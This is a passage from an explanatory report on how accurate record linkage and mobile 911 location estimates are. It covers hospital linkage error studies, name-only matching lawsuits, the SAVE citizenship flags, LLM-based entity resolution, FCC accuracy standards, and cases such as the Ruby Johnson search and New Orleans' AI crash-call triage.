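| Sex | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Postcode | Agrees | 0.68 | 0.00001 | 16.05 |
| Hospital's patient number | Disagrees | 0.62 | 0.00002 | −1.40 |
| NHS number | Missing | 0.90 | 0.00001 | −3.32 |
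| Total | | | | 24.7 |

Counting the missing NHS number as a disagreement brings the total within 0.04 of the one the researchers report for such pairs. They used a single threshold of 21.5, so they would link the two records. England's older fixed rules had missed 3,642 pairs like this in the sample, more than any other kind.

But the boy in York could be the twin brother of the boy in Leeds. Twin boys have the same birth date, sex and postcode, and their patient numbers differ, so the score is 24.7 whether the records belong to one boy or to twins. The method adds up the weights on the assumption that fields agree or disagree independently of one another, as the UK Ministry of Justice points out in the guide to its linkage software, Splink. For twins, all the positive weights come from being born together into one household. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that multiple births were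 one of the main sources of false matches. A utility would have the same trouble with a father and son who are both called Jorge Alvarez and live at number 41.

### Why a tiny error rate can produce many wrong people

Suppose the utility compares a list of 10,000 people suspected of meter fraud with its 1,000,000 customers. That makes ten billion pairs. If the software wrongly links only one pair in ten million, it still produces 1,000 false matches. If 2,000 people on the list really are customers and the software finds all of them, the share of its matches that are right is

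$$\frac{2{,}000}{2{,}000 + 10^{10} \times 10^{-7}} = \frac{2}{3}$$

so one match in three accuses the wrong person. The same arithmetic applies when police compare faces on camera with millions of photographs.

The software in this example correctly leaves 99.99999% of non-matching pairs unlinked. Statisticians call that figure specificity, but it doesn't help the clerk, who needs the precision, which is the share of links that are right. *Data linkage in medical research* recommends reporting precision because non-matching pairs usually far outnumber matching ones.

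A score becomes a probability only after an adjustment for how rare true matches are. The Ministry of Justice's guide does this by adding a term to the sum of the weights:

$$M = \log_2\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \sum_i w_i$$

Here $\lambda$ is the probability that two records picked at random match, and $w_i$ is the weight of field $i$. For the fraud list, $\lambda$ is 2,000 in ten billion, or one in five million, which lowers every score by about 22.3 points. A pair that scored 24.7 would be about 85% likely to refer to the same person. A pair that scored 21.5, the hospital threshold, would be about 37% likely to. If the utility instead searched for one person among 100 customers, and that person was certain to be among them, a pair that scored 21.5 would be more than 99.99% likely to match.

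Some software leaves this adjustment out. Health Samurai's tool for matching patient records converts the sum of the weights into a score between 0 and 1 by assuming that a match was as likely as not before the comparison. A total weight of 21.5 becomes a score of 0.9999997. The company's documentation warns users to treat the score as a ranking and not as a measured probability, but an agent that receives only the tool's result won't see the warning. If the utility's gate accepted any score above 0.8, it would accept this pair on the fraud list, where the real chance of a match is 37%.

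The same score can mean different things in different programs. Alexandersson (2024), in *Comparing the linkage performance of fastLink, Match\*Pro and Splink*, tested the three programs on simulated records to find the threshold at which each would make almost no false matches. That threshold was 0.995 for fastLink and 0.999999999 for Splink. At those settings, with Social Security numbers available, Splink made four false matches and found about 627,000 of the 660,227 true ones, while fastLink made 15 and found about 577,000. A company that switched programs but kept its old threshold could get many more false matches without any warning.

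### Error rates in hospital records

Three studies measured both kinds of error in real patient records:

- Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, ran England's fixed matching rules on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care. A specialist registry had already worked out which admissions belonged to the same child.
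- Grannis, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching*, tested two programs on records from Indiana's health information exchange. Two people reviewed each of 30,000 pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. One program compared only the patient records. The other also used outside data, such as past addresses from credit files.
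- Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, studied 849,157 patients at two neighbouring hospital systems in Los Angeles. They compared the matching rules in everyday use with a commercial machine-learning program at three thresholds, and reviewed about 200 pairs from each of six groups.

| Records | Method | Links that were wrong (%) | True matches missed (%) |
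|---|---|---|---|
| British intensive care, 2004–2014 | Fixed rules | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Indiana | Patient records only | 0.05 | 36.3 |
| Indiana | With outside data | 0.04 | 6.5 |
| Los Angeles, 2021–2023 | Rules in everyday use | 0.4 | 38.5 |
| Los Angeles | Machine learning, strict | 0 | 69.4 |
| Los Angeles | Machine learning, middle | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Los Angeles | Machine learning, loose | 1.3 | 3.2 |

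False matches are rare in all of these systems, largely because the designers accepted missed matches to avoid them. Wrongly merged medical records are hard to separate, but a doctor who can't find a patient's old record can usually ask the patient. Missed matches would be a bigger problem for an agent at the utility, because a search that misses Jorge's record under "Alvares" can return only Julia's.

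The average also understates the error rate for borderline matches. At the loose threshold in Los Angeles, 1.3% of all links were wrong, but among the pairs linked only at that threshold, 18% were wrong (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%). An agent about to act on a borderline match should use the 18% figure. Every pair the reviewers examined had identical birth dates, and the false matches included twins and people with similar common names.

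Even at the lowest of these error rates, the utility should ask the $5 question about the house number, because the question breaks even at about one wrong cut-off in 3,600. Indiana's better program was wrong in one link in 2,500, and at that rate the question prevents $7.20 of harm on average. That program also had birth dates, phone numbers and Social Security numbers to match on, while the clerk gave the agent an initial, a surname and a street. The everyday rules in Los Angeles were wrong in about one link in 250, but the sample was small and the true rate could be as high as one in 45.

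The human reviewers are an imperfect standard. In Indiana, the first two reviewers disagreed on 3.9% of the pairs in one half of the sample and 13.2% in the other. The second half included 5,972 pairs that agreed only on name, sex and birth date. The reviewers decided that in 2,784 of these pairs both records belonged to the same person, but the program that used outside data accepted none of them. In Los Angeles, Bell and colleagues could count a match as missed only if one of the two systems had found it, so the real number of missed matches is probably higher.

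Linkage is much more accurate when records are more complete. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues' 2017 study covered general hospital admissions of children and young adults. The fixed rules missed 8.6% of true matches in records from 1998 to 2003 but only 0.4% in those from 2010 to 2015, when far fewer records lacked an NHS number. In the older records, a strict threshold produced 2.5% false matches and 6.8% missed matches, while the middle threshold produced 3.6% false matches and 2.4% missed matches. In the newest records, the two thresholds gave almost the same results.

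England has since changed its method. Chan, Barnett and colleagues (2026) report in *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care* that the share of eligible patients with linked hospital data rose from 72.1% to 79.0% in the larger of two databases. But the definition of an eligible patient changed at the same time, and a rise in the number of links doesn't show how many of the new ones are wrong.

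### Differences between ethnic groups

In the intensive care records, 11 of the 1,032 Black patients with repeat admissions (1.1%) had at least one false match, compared with 34 of the 15,184 white patients (0.2%). After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, deprivation and other differences, the odds of a false match were 4.1 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 3.2 times as high for Asian patients. Because there were so few cases, the figure for Black patients could be anywhere from 1.8 to 9.4.

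Black patients also had 3.6 times the odds of a missed match, and Asian patients 1.35 times. A stricter threshold would reduce these patients' false matches but split even more of their records, and a looser one would do the opposite, so reducing both errors requires better data or a better method. In the general hospital records from 2010 to 2015, the fixed rules missed 31.6% of true matches for patients with a foreign postcode, which in this data includes Scotland and Wales. Adding a scoring step cut that to 0.8%. In the 2004 to 2009 records, it cut missed matches from 4.4% to 0.6% for patients recorded as Chinese or "other", and from 1.0% to 0.4% for white patients.

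The pattern appears in other English records too. *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome*, a study of mental health patients in south-east London, found that white patients were more likely than those in any other recorded ethnic group to match with a hospital or death record.

Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the Fellegi-Sunter method on four sets of Indiana records, checking its links against 62,000 reviewed pairs (*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*). Between 2% and 15% of links were wrong, depending on the racial group and the database. The clearest differences were between databases. For Asian, Black and white people, matching was less accurate in newborn screening records than in the general exchange. The paper gives the lowest share of true matches found for any racial group as 58% in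 one place and 85% in another, so the size of the worst shortfall is unclear.

A low error rate across all the utility's customers could therefore hide a much higher rate among those named Alvarez. Two strangers are more likely to share a common surname than a rare one, so agreement on "Alvarez" should get a lower weight. The weights in the hospital example don't account for how common each value is.

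### Matching on a name, or a name and a birth date

Some companies have matched people on much less. From 2002 the credit bureau TransUnion sold lenders an alert that compared only a customer's first and last name with the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report flagged him as a potential match, and his wife had to buy it in her name.

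Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert in their files. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages in federal court. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the false alerts in their files. A company that weighs the cost of a check against its own liability can therefore ignore many of its false matches until somebody acts on one.

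Later in 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in an advisory opinion that matching records by name alone breaks the law on consumer reports, which requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The bureau withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The law itself did not change, so people can still sue over name-only matches, but they can no longer cite the opinion as the regulator's current view. In 2018 the tenant-screening company RealPage paid $3 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's allegations that its loose matching had attached other people's criminal records to rental applicants.

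In a large list, matching records on both name and birth date can still link them to the wrong person. Suppose 10,000 voters share a name, and their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,000 days. They form about 50 million pairs, of which around 2,800 will share a birth date by chance.

An early draft of *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2017) reports more than two million cases in which votes in the 2012 US presidential election were recorded under the same first name, last name and birth date. Counting these matches as double votes would wrongly suggest widespread fraud. In the published version, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) modelled how many matches between different people to expect by chance, and estimated that about one voter in 4,000 had cast two ballots. Even that estimate may be too high, because if a clerk marks the wrong person as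 having voted, that person can appear in the records to have voted twice.

The researchers also estimated the effect of a suggested policy of deleting the older of two registrations that shared a name and birth date. In a group of states that shared Social Security numbers, the policy could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Some of those 300 may not involve mistaken identity, since a voter who moved and registered again might still have cast a single legitimate vote under the older registration. But a policy that treats a match as proof would harm these voters too.

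### Citizenship flags in the SAVE system

The US government's SAVE system once checked, one person at a time, whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the government connected it to Social Security data and let states upload their whole voter lists. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the system had checked more than 60 million voters and flagged 21,000 of them, or 0.035%, as potential noncitizens. Because so few voters were flagged, accuracy measured across all voters would look excellent even if every flag were wrong.

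The Washington Times (2026) reported that the government had lowered its accuracy target for SAVE from 99% to 97%, and that measured accuracy was 98% in 2025. The 98% figure comes from manual reviews by agency staff, so it doesn't show what share of flagged voters were citizens.

ProPublica and The Texas Tribune asked county officials what became of the flagged voters, and the table gives some of the results. For the two Missouri counties, the last column shows how many names the state removed when it issued a corrected list. For the Texas counties, it shows how many flagged voters turned out to be citizens.

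| County | Flagged | Cleared so far |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 |
| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 |
| Duval County, Texas | 3 | 3 |

Across the 97 Texas counties that sent data, just over 5% of flagged voters proved to be citizens. That is a minimum, because many people never answered the letter. In Denton County, officials got a clear answer for only 26 of the 84 flagged people. Twelve were citizens, and the other 14 had marked on their forms that they weren't, but staff had registered them anyway. In Polk County, Florida, officials told PolitiFact that they had confirmed 69 flagged people as noncitizens.

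Most of the explained errors had causes other than false matches. SAVE often found the right person but reported outdated information about them. Many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security records may never be updated to show their citizenship. The Department of Homeland Security has more current records, but searching them requires an immigration number that the system can't always find, which results in a missed match. Requiring a higher match score would not have prevented either problem. The utility would also be using outdated information if it correctly matched Jorge to number 41 after he had moved out.

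Officials handled the flags differently. Missouri told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting before anyone had verified the results. Texas told counties to ask flagged voters for proof of citizenship and remove anyone who didn't reply. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager, lost his registration that way and got it back after he renewed his passport. By December 2025, a Justice Department official was saying publicly that the checks had found several thousand noncitizens registered to vote. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that the department declined to say whether these were confirmed or only potential noncitizens.

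A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the expanded system was unlawful. In September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use it again for now, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

### Language models as matchers

An agent that decides whether "J. Alvarez" and "Jorge Alvares" are the same customer is doing record linkage without any published values of $m$ and $u$. Developers also use language models on purpose to clean up whole databases. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution*, describe how most of these systems work:

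1. Blocking puts similar records into groups, because comparing every record with every other would take too long.
2. Matching asks the language model whether two records within a group describe the same thing.
3. Clustering merges the matches. If record A matches B, and B matches C, all three become one.

Each step can introduce errors that the later ones can't repair. If blocking puts "Alvarez" and "Alvares" in different groups, the model never compares them, so a more capable model wouldn't help. In the matching step, the model evaluates each pair separately, so it may match a record for "J. Alvarez" to both Jorge and Julia. Clustering then merges Jorge and Julia into one customer, even though the model never matched them to each other.

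A low error rate per pair can therefore become a high error rate per merge. If Jorge has four records and Julia has three, there are 12 ways to pair one of his with one of hers, and a single wrong answer joins all seven. If the model wrongly matches 1% of such pairs and its errors are independent, the chance of a false merge is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\%$$

The errors are probably not independent, since the shared initial would mislead the model each time. That dependence would make the chance lower than 11%.

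Alper, a system built by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, is designed to avoid this by treating every link as provisional. It connects each record to its most similar neighbours, resolves clear cases from the pattern of connections, and uses its limited language-model queries on the doubtful ones. It did better than two earlier language-model systems, BatchER and LLM-CER, on eight benchmark datasets. Some of these datasets contain products or films, and merging two cameras by mistake is a much smaller problem than merging two customers.

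Benchmark scores for matchers are also hard to turn into a rate of false merges. A common one is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of true matches found. In Indiana, the program that used only patient records got just one link in 2,000 wrong, but it missed so many true matches that its F-score was 77.8%. A language model that got 77.8% on both measures would have the same F-score, but more than one in five of its links would be wrong.

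### What data would settle the matter

To find out how far it can trust a match score, a company would have to check a random sample of its own record pairs at each score level, including pairs just below the threshold. It would need to establish who each record belongs to from evidence that the software didn't use. At the utility, somebody could phone both customers or compare their signed contracts. Relying on complaints instead would miss the mistakes that people don't notice.

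Few organisations have a reliable standard for checking their record links. *A case study of using Splink* (Cleaton, Hall and colleagues, 2024) tested the quality of Splink's links against a large set of confirmed duplicates from the census of England and Wales, in which some people had responded twice. A similar set for customer records would need to include enough relatives at the same address, people with common surnames and people who have moved to give a separate error rate for each group.

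The samples would also have to be much larger than those in most of the hospital studies. Bell and colleagues found no false matches among the 200 pairs they reviewed from one group, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The utility would need about 10,800 error-free checks at each score level before it could skip the $5 question and let the agent act alone at that level.

For an agent, the sample should come from the matches it was about to act on. These differ from the matches in the whole database, because a clerk who types "J. Alvarez on Elm Street" sends the agent to the records that are easiest to confuse. The utility would need to keep the clerk's request, every candidate the search returned, their scores and the account the agent chose, and then find out which customer the clerk meant.

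## How precisely an emergency call from a mobile phone is located

If a caller reports a gas leak on Elm Street and hangs up, the 911 centre still has an estimate of where the phone was. Its advantage over a match score from record-linkage software is that it can come with a radius and the probability that the phone is inside it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone carriers, also sets minimum accuracy standards for these estimates, but a location that only just meets them seldom identifies a single home.

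### How a phone finds its position

A phone and its network can work out where the phone is in several ways:

- From satellites. The phone times the signals from GPS satellites and calculates its distance from each. This works well outdoors, but buildings weaken and reflect the signals.
- From Wi-Fi. The phone picks up nearby routers and looks up their positions in a database built from other phones' measurements.
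- From cell towers. The network knows which tower is handling the call and can estimate the phone's distance from several. This is usually the least precise method.
- From air pressure, which gives height. Pressure near sea level falls by about 12 pascals per metre, so going up one floor changes it by about 36. The weather can easily change it by more than that, so the reading needs a correction from a nearby weather station or something similar.

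Most phones now combine these methods when somebody calls 911. Google calls its version Emergency Location Service, and Apple calls its version Hybridized Emergency Location. In the six test cities where carriers report on live calls, the share of calls that relied on such combined methods rose from 17% in 2017 to 80% in 2022, according to the FCC's proposed rules, *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025).

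The rules in force, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *911 Service*, require the carrier to send the emergency call centre the phone's latitude and longitude. If the centre asks, the carrier must also send an uncertainty radius at 90% confidence, which means the phone should be within that radius of the reported position in nine calls out of ten. The carrier must add a height if it uses technology that measures one, and a floor number if it has one. Where technically feasible, it must also send a dispatchable location, which is a street address plus the flat, room or other detail needed to find the caller.

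The height is hard to use as it arrives. Carriers measure it from an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the Earth's surface, and not from the pavement. To get the height above ground, somebody has to subtract the height of the ground at that spot:

$$h_{\text{above ground}} = h_{\text{above ellipsoid}} - h_{\text{ground}}(x, y)$$

A phone 1,612 metres above the ellipsoid, in a building where the ground is at 1,600 metres, is 12 metres, or about four floors, above the street. But the ground height depends on the horizontal position $(x, y)$, which is also an estimate. On a street with a 10% slope, a horizontal error of 50 metres can change the calculated height above the street by 5 metres, which is more than one floor. APCO, an association of public-safety communications officials, warned the FCC about this problem and added that it is hard to pinpoint a phone horizontally inside a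 building.

### The accuracy standards

A carrier must provide either a dispatchable location or coordinates within 50 metres of the phone for 80% of wireless 911 calls. The FCC adopted this standard in 2015 and phased it in over six years. The vertical standard, from 2019, requires a height within 3 metres of the phone's for 80% of calls from phones that can measure height without new hardware. The carriers' trade association, CTIA, had proposed 5 metres.

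Since these are separate standards, a carrier can meet both even if only 60% of calls are accurate both horizontally and vertically. This happens if the two kinds of error never fall on the same calls. The share is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if the errors are independent, and 80% if they always fall on the same calls.

The horizontal standard also sets no limit on the other fifth of calls, so a carrier complies even if its locations for those calls are two kilometres out. An older rule for phones that find their own position, which applies only to outdoor measurements, requires accuracy within 50 metres for 67% of calls and within 150 metres for 90%. In 2025 the FCC asked whether to delete the older rule, on the grounds that the newer thresholds are stricter and also cover indoor calls. The newer standard is stricter at 50 metres, but deleting the older rule would remove the only limit on larger errors.

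### How averaging can hide weak results

Carriers can't check their accuracy on live calls because most callers' exact locations are unknown. Instead, they use a test bed, in which testers place calls from known positions inside buildings in dense urban, urban, suburban and rural areas and compare the reported locations with the true ones. A carrier that certifies it has followed the testing and reporting rules is presumed to comply with the accuracy requirements.

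In the tests that ended in May 2022, the carriers combined the four results into one, weighting each kind of terrain by its share of live 911 calls. Most calls come from suburbs, which have few tall buildings, so the places where height matters most had little effect on the combined result. The invented figures below show how this weighting could let a carrier pass.

| Terrain | Share of 911 calls (%) | Test calls within 3 metres (%) | Contribution to the average |
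|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 60 | 90 | 54.0 |
| Rural | 10 | 90 | 9.0 |
| Urban | 20 | 65 | 13.0 |
| Dense urban | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| All | 100 | | 80.5 |

The carrier meets the 80% standard even though its height estimates are off by more than 3 metres for most calls from the densest districts. The carriers' results also combined Google's and Apple's technologies, which could likewise hide a weak result for one kind of phone.

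It isn't clear whether anything like this happened. The carriers submitted the test results in confidence, and the public-safety bodies that have seen some of them signed agreements that restrict what they can disclose. The reports on live calls don't help, because they record which technology located each call but not how far off the location was, and they don't separate indoor calls from outdoor ones.

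### Calls that arrive with an address

A dispatchable location identifies the door a responder should go to, so public-safety bodies prefer it to coordinates, and the FCC has required it since 2022 wherever technically feasible. In 2023 and part of 2024, the three nationwide carriers reported 310,542 calls with a dispatchable location, equal to 0.89% of the number of calls they reported with a height.

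The original plan was to locate callers with a national database of addresses. Every Wi-Fi router broadcasts an identifier, and the National Emergency Address Database would have recorded the street address and room of millions of routers and indoor beacons, so that a phone that detected a known router could be matched to its address. The carriers agreed to build the database in 2014 but gave up in early 2020, citing problems with testing and a lack of participation by other companies. Cable companies, whose customers own many of the routers, had told the FCC that the data was commercially sensitive and that they worried rivals might misuse it. The federal rules still defined the database in August 2026.

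The remaining sources of addresses can also be wrong. A customer who makes calls over Wi-Fi registers an address with the carrier, but may call from somewhere else. People who use a small indoor base station to improve their signal may take it with them when they move. The 911 centre then receives a complete and precise address for the home they left.

Reverse geocoding could supply an address for many more calls. In 2025 the FCC asked whether horizontal positions were accurate enough to do this with little risk of error. Under the current rule, a carrier must validate the street address and, as far as possible, check it against other location information before sending it. In 2020 the FCC found that no standard existed for expressing how uncertain an address is, and in 2025 it was still asking about progress on one.

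### Calls that reach the wrong centre

A location error can send a call to the wrong centre before anyone answers it. For a long time, networks routed 911 calls by cell tower, and a tower near a county line can serve phones on both sides, so a call could reach a centre that couldn't send help and had to transfer it. The consumer-advice article *Why 911 can't always find you when you call* (Komando, 2026) puts the number of such calls at 23 million a year.

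The FCC (2024) adopted rules that require carriers to route emergency calls by the phone's own position, and expected millions more calls to reach the right call centre without a transfer. It had previously found that an extra minute of response time increases deaths. Choosing the right centre requires much less precision than finding a door, because an error of 50 metres can change the choice only if the caller is close to a boundary.

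### The 2025 proposals

In March 2025 the FCC proposed several changes to the accuracy rules:

- Carriers would send the height above ground as well as the height above the ellipsoid.
- A technology would have to meet the 3-metre standard separately in each kind of terrain, with no averaging between them.
- Three public-safety bodies and the smaller carriers could get the full test data within 30 days, free of charge, though still in confidence. The three bodies could also challenge how a technology passed.
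- Carriers would report which technology produced each dispatchable location.

It also asked whether to tighten the 50-metre standard and how to increase the number of calls with a dispatchable location, but didn't propose specific rules for either.

Carriers opposed much of this. In Communications Daily's *Carriers Question Need for Revised Wireless Location Accuracy Rules* (2025), CTIA calls for more testing before any new standard, and the Competitive Carriers Association says there is "near-universal opposition" to separate tests for each kind of terrain. The National Association of State 911 Administrators supported separate tests in the same round of comments, because a carrier can meet a single 80% requirement while failing in some kinds of terrain. The administrators have the better argument, since accurate heights in the suburbs don't help a person on the tenth floor of a city tower.

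Carriers want 911 centres or their suppliers to convert the current figure to height above ground, and emergency-communications groups disagree about whether carriers should do it instead. APCO has said that few centres have the resources even to explore how to use the current figure. The SBC's *Policy Initiative*, from a coalition that campaigns for better emergency communications in buildings, also backs height above ground because responders can use it immediately. But the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), whose members run 911 services, says that a conversion by the carrier would be less useful than one based on local data, and that the necessary technical standards would take years, though in 2020 it had told the FCC that making carriers pay for a basic conversion would be reasonable.

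Subtracting the ground height is easy, and the US Geological Survey provides a free national map of ground heights on a grid of about 10 metres. If carriers sent both figures, as the FCC proposed, a centre with better local maps could still do its own conversion. The horizontal error would remain whether the carrier or the centre did the conversion.

The two sides also disagree about why so few calls have a dispatchable location. CTIA says that nobody has brought a scalable, technically ready solution to the test bed. APCO had complained earlier that there were no plans to test such solutions there, including ones already available to the carriers. In its June 2025 comments, APCO asked the FCC to make carriers responsible for sending the best available location by any technically feasible means.

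By 13 August 2026 the main proposals had not become rules. The regulations still called for height above the ellipsoid and did not require a technology to pass in each kind of terrain. The FCC made a smaller change in May by letting T-Mobile use Europe's Galileo satellites as well as GPS to locate 911 callers, which AT&T has been allowed to do since 2020. In T-Mobile's laboratory tests, accuracy with both systems was about equal to GPS alone or better, according to the FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements; T-Mobile USA, Inc. Request for Authorization* (2026). A larger FCC order in June dealt with the reliability of newer 911 networks, not location accuracy.

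### From a circle to a door

A circle with a radius of 50 metres has an area of

$$\pi \times 50^2 \approx 7{,}854 \text{ m}^2 \approx 0.79 \text{ hectares}$$

Under the FCC's standard, the caller is within 50 metres of the estimated location in 80% of calls. At 25 homes per hectare, a fairly ordinary suburban density, a circle of that radius contains about 20 homes. If all 20 are equally likely, each has a 4% chance of being the right one.

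Small errors are usually more common than large ones, which improves the odds for the home at the centre. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve in each direction and 80% of calls fall within 50 metres. The probability that the phone is within $r$ metres of the pin is then

$$P(r) = 1 - 5^{-(r/50)^2}$$

Each home has a plot of 400 square metres, about the area of a circle with a radius of 11.3 metres. Even if the pin is in the middle of a plot, the formula gives only an 8% chance that the caller is on it. The 90% radius in this example is about 60 metres, and it would have to shrink to about 11 metres for a responder who went to the nearest home to be right nine times out of ten.

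These figures describe a carrier that only just meets the standard. Many phones are located much more accurately, especially outdoors. A caller in a farmhouse may be the only person within 200 metres, but a caller in a tower block is harder to find. A height accurate to within 3 metres, or about one floor, could put the caller on the reported floor, the one above or the one below. With six flats on each floor, responders would have 18 flats to check, provided they were in the right tower. NENA and the International Association of Fire Chiefs have both warned the FCC that a 50-metre error can send responders to the wrong building.

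If a tool reverse geocodes the pin and passes an agent only the resulting address, the agent won't know about the other 19 homes. NENA's guidance on mapping 911 calls in three dimensions warns against a similar loss of information. It says systems should use converted values only internally and not pass them on to the next system.

### The search of Ruby Johnson's home

In January 2022 somebody stole a truck from a hotel in downtown Denver. The truck contained six guns, two drones, $4,000 in cash and an old iPhone. The owner used Apple's Find My app to look for the phone. The app put it at a house in the Montbello neighbourhood, but with a radius that covered several homes on multiple blocks (Colorado Politics, 2025).

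The house belonged to Ruby Johnson, who was 78 and lived alone. The truck's owner drove there and didn't see his truck, but did see a garage big enough to hold it. Denver police also went to look, and saw only Johnson inside and nothing suspicious. A detective and a sergeant had doubts about seeking a warrant based on the app. The detective spoke to a prosecutor and then got the warrant. On January 4, a SWAT team with automatic weapons searched the house for hours. The police found nothing, because Johnson had no connection with the theft.

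No AI agent was involved, and a phone-finding app is not the 911 system, but here too the police went from a circle of possible locations to the address at its centre. What they learned there did little to distinguish Johnson's house from its neighbours, since any house with a large garage would have looked as suspicious. The truck's absence was weak evidence against the address, and nobody seems to have given it much weight. The police were also looking for a truck, which might not have been near the phone, since a thief could have thrown the phone away or left it somewhere else.

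In 2024 a jury awarded Johnson $3.76 million, including $1.25 million in punitive damages against each officer. She had sued under a new state law that lets people take police to court for violating their rights under the Colorado constitution, as KUNC's *A woman wins $3.8 million verdict after SWAT team searches wrong home* (2024) explains. An appeals court reversed the verdict in May 2025 because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong instructions, according to *Ruby Johnson v. Gary Staab and Gregory Buschy*, a page by the ACLU of Colorado, whose lawyers represent her. Johnson had to prove that any false statements or omissions in the warrant application were intentional or reckless. The state's supreme court declined to hear the case in January 2026, and the trial court scheduled a new trial for November 30.

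The ACLU argues that the app clearly showed that nobody could tell exactly where the phone was, and that the detective told the judge otherwise. If a jury decides that the detective made an honest mistake about the radius, Johnson may get nothing. An uninvolved person would then bear the loss, as happens when the utility cuts off Julia.

### Duplicate crash calls in New Orleans

New Orleans uses AI to decide whether two 911 calls are about the same crash. The city's 911 director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings in 20 or more calls. While operators answer them, someone calling about a heart attack may have to wait.

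In August 2026 the Shreveport Times reported that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of people, and several national outlets repeated the story. It was wrong, and the newspaper later corrected it, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). The city's 911 agency gives its own account in Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). It has used the tool since autumn 2023, and only for crashes:

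1. Somebody has already reported the crash, and responders know about it.
2. All the operators are busy, and a new call comes in from within 200 metres of the crash.
3. The AI asks the caller whether they are calling about the accident at that location.
4. If the caller gives any answer other than yes, in any language, the call goes back into the queue for a human operator.
5. If the caller says yes, the AI explains that the agency knows about the crash. It tells callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and says that others may hang up.

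Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* describes a system that sends every call from within 200 metres of a live crash straight to the AI. In the agency's version, the AI answers only when no operator is free. Fasold estimates that the tool saves at least two hours of operators' time a day, and says the agency is about 40% short of full staffing.

The danger is that the AI will match a call about one crash to another crash nearby. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, 16 times the area of the 50-metre circle, and in a busy district two crashes can easily happen inside it. Traffic backing up from the first may cause the second. Suppose a driver sees a motorcyclist hit a van 150 metres from an earlier collision. The AI asks about "the accident" and names a junction. The driver doesn't know the street names, assumes there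 is only one accident, says yes and hangs up. The agency has a recording of the call, but no operator has heard about the motorcyclist.

Several things reduce this risk. The AI names the location, so a caller who knows the area can correct it. If the caller's answer is unclear, the call goes to a human, and an injured person who follows the instructions will stay on the line. Other witnesses may also call. If each caller independently had a 70% chance of making the driver's mistake, the chance that all of 20 callers would make it is 0.7²⁰, about 0.08%. With only two callers, it is 49%. The system is therefore most likely to miss a second crash that few people saw. Since every caller hears the same question, their mistakes may not be independent.

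An open question such as "What vehicles are involved?" could help, because the caller would have to describe the crash without prompting. The AI could compare the answer with the existing report and send any mismatch to an operator. But each call would take longer, and many callers would not have had a good view.

The agency says its compliance team has heavily audited the tool, but it gives no rate for wrongly merged crashes. In one known case of a wrong early label, an AI agent answered the first two calls about the Bourbon Street terrorist attack, and the agency had the attack listed as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. The error was brief because the AI passed the calls to a human. Under the agency's current description, the AI would have answered only if somebody had already reported a crash nearby, so either somebody had or the tool worked differently then. In *OPCD responds to article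 on use of AI* (Fasold), the director says that a human is the default for any call outside the tool's narrow purpose.

### Acting on a probable location

A rough location is much more useful for choosing between known candidates than for finding a target from nothing. In the case of the Alvarez gas leak, if the plots on Elm Street are 20 metres wide, numbers 41 and 14 are about 280 metres apart. A pin near number 41 with a 60-metre radius therefore strongly favours Jorge's house over Julia's. It couldn't distinguish Jorge's house from the ones next door, but the caller's words rule those out. At Johnson's house, by contrast, only the pin connected the address with the theft.

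Before treating a location as an address, an agent could count the addresses inside the uncertainty circle and look for independent evidence that rules out all but one. It can do this only if the tool returns the radius and confidence level along with the pin. If the tool returns only an address, the agent should treat it as one candidate among an unknown number.

Some actions need a more precise location than others. An ambulance can set off before the dispatcher has the house number, because almost all of the journey is the same for all 20 homes in a 50-metre circle. Once on the right street, the crew can also look for an open door or someone waving. But a search warrant or a power cut applies to one particular home, so getting close doesn't help if the home is the wrong one.

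Even if the agent lists every address in the circle, the list will miss the right one in one call out of ten, because at 90% confidence the phone is outside the circle that often. If the pin for the gas leak had landed near number 41 on one of those calls, the leak could still be at Julia's house, number 14. The agent could send a crew to number 41 first, but it should not tell them to ignore number 14.

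## How one wrong record or address spreads through later decisions

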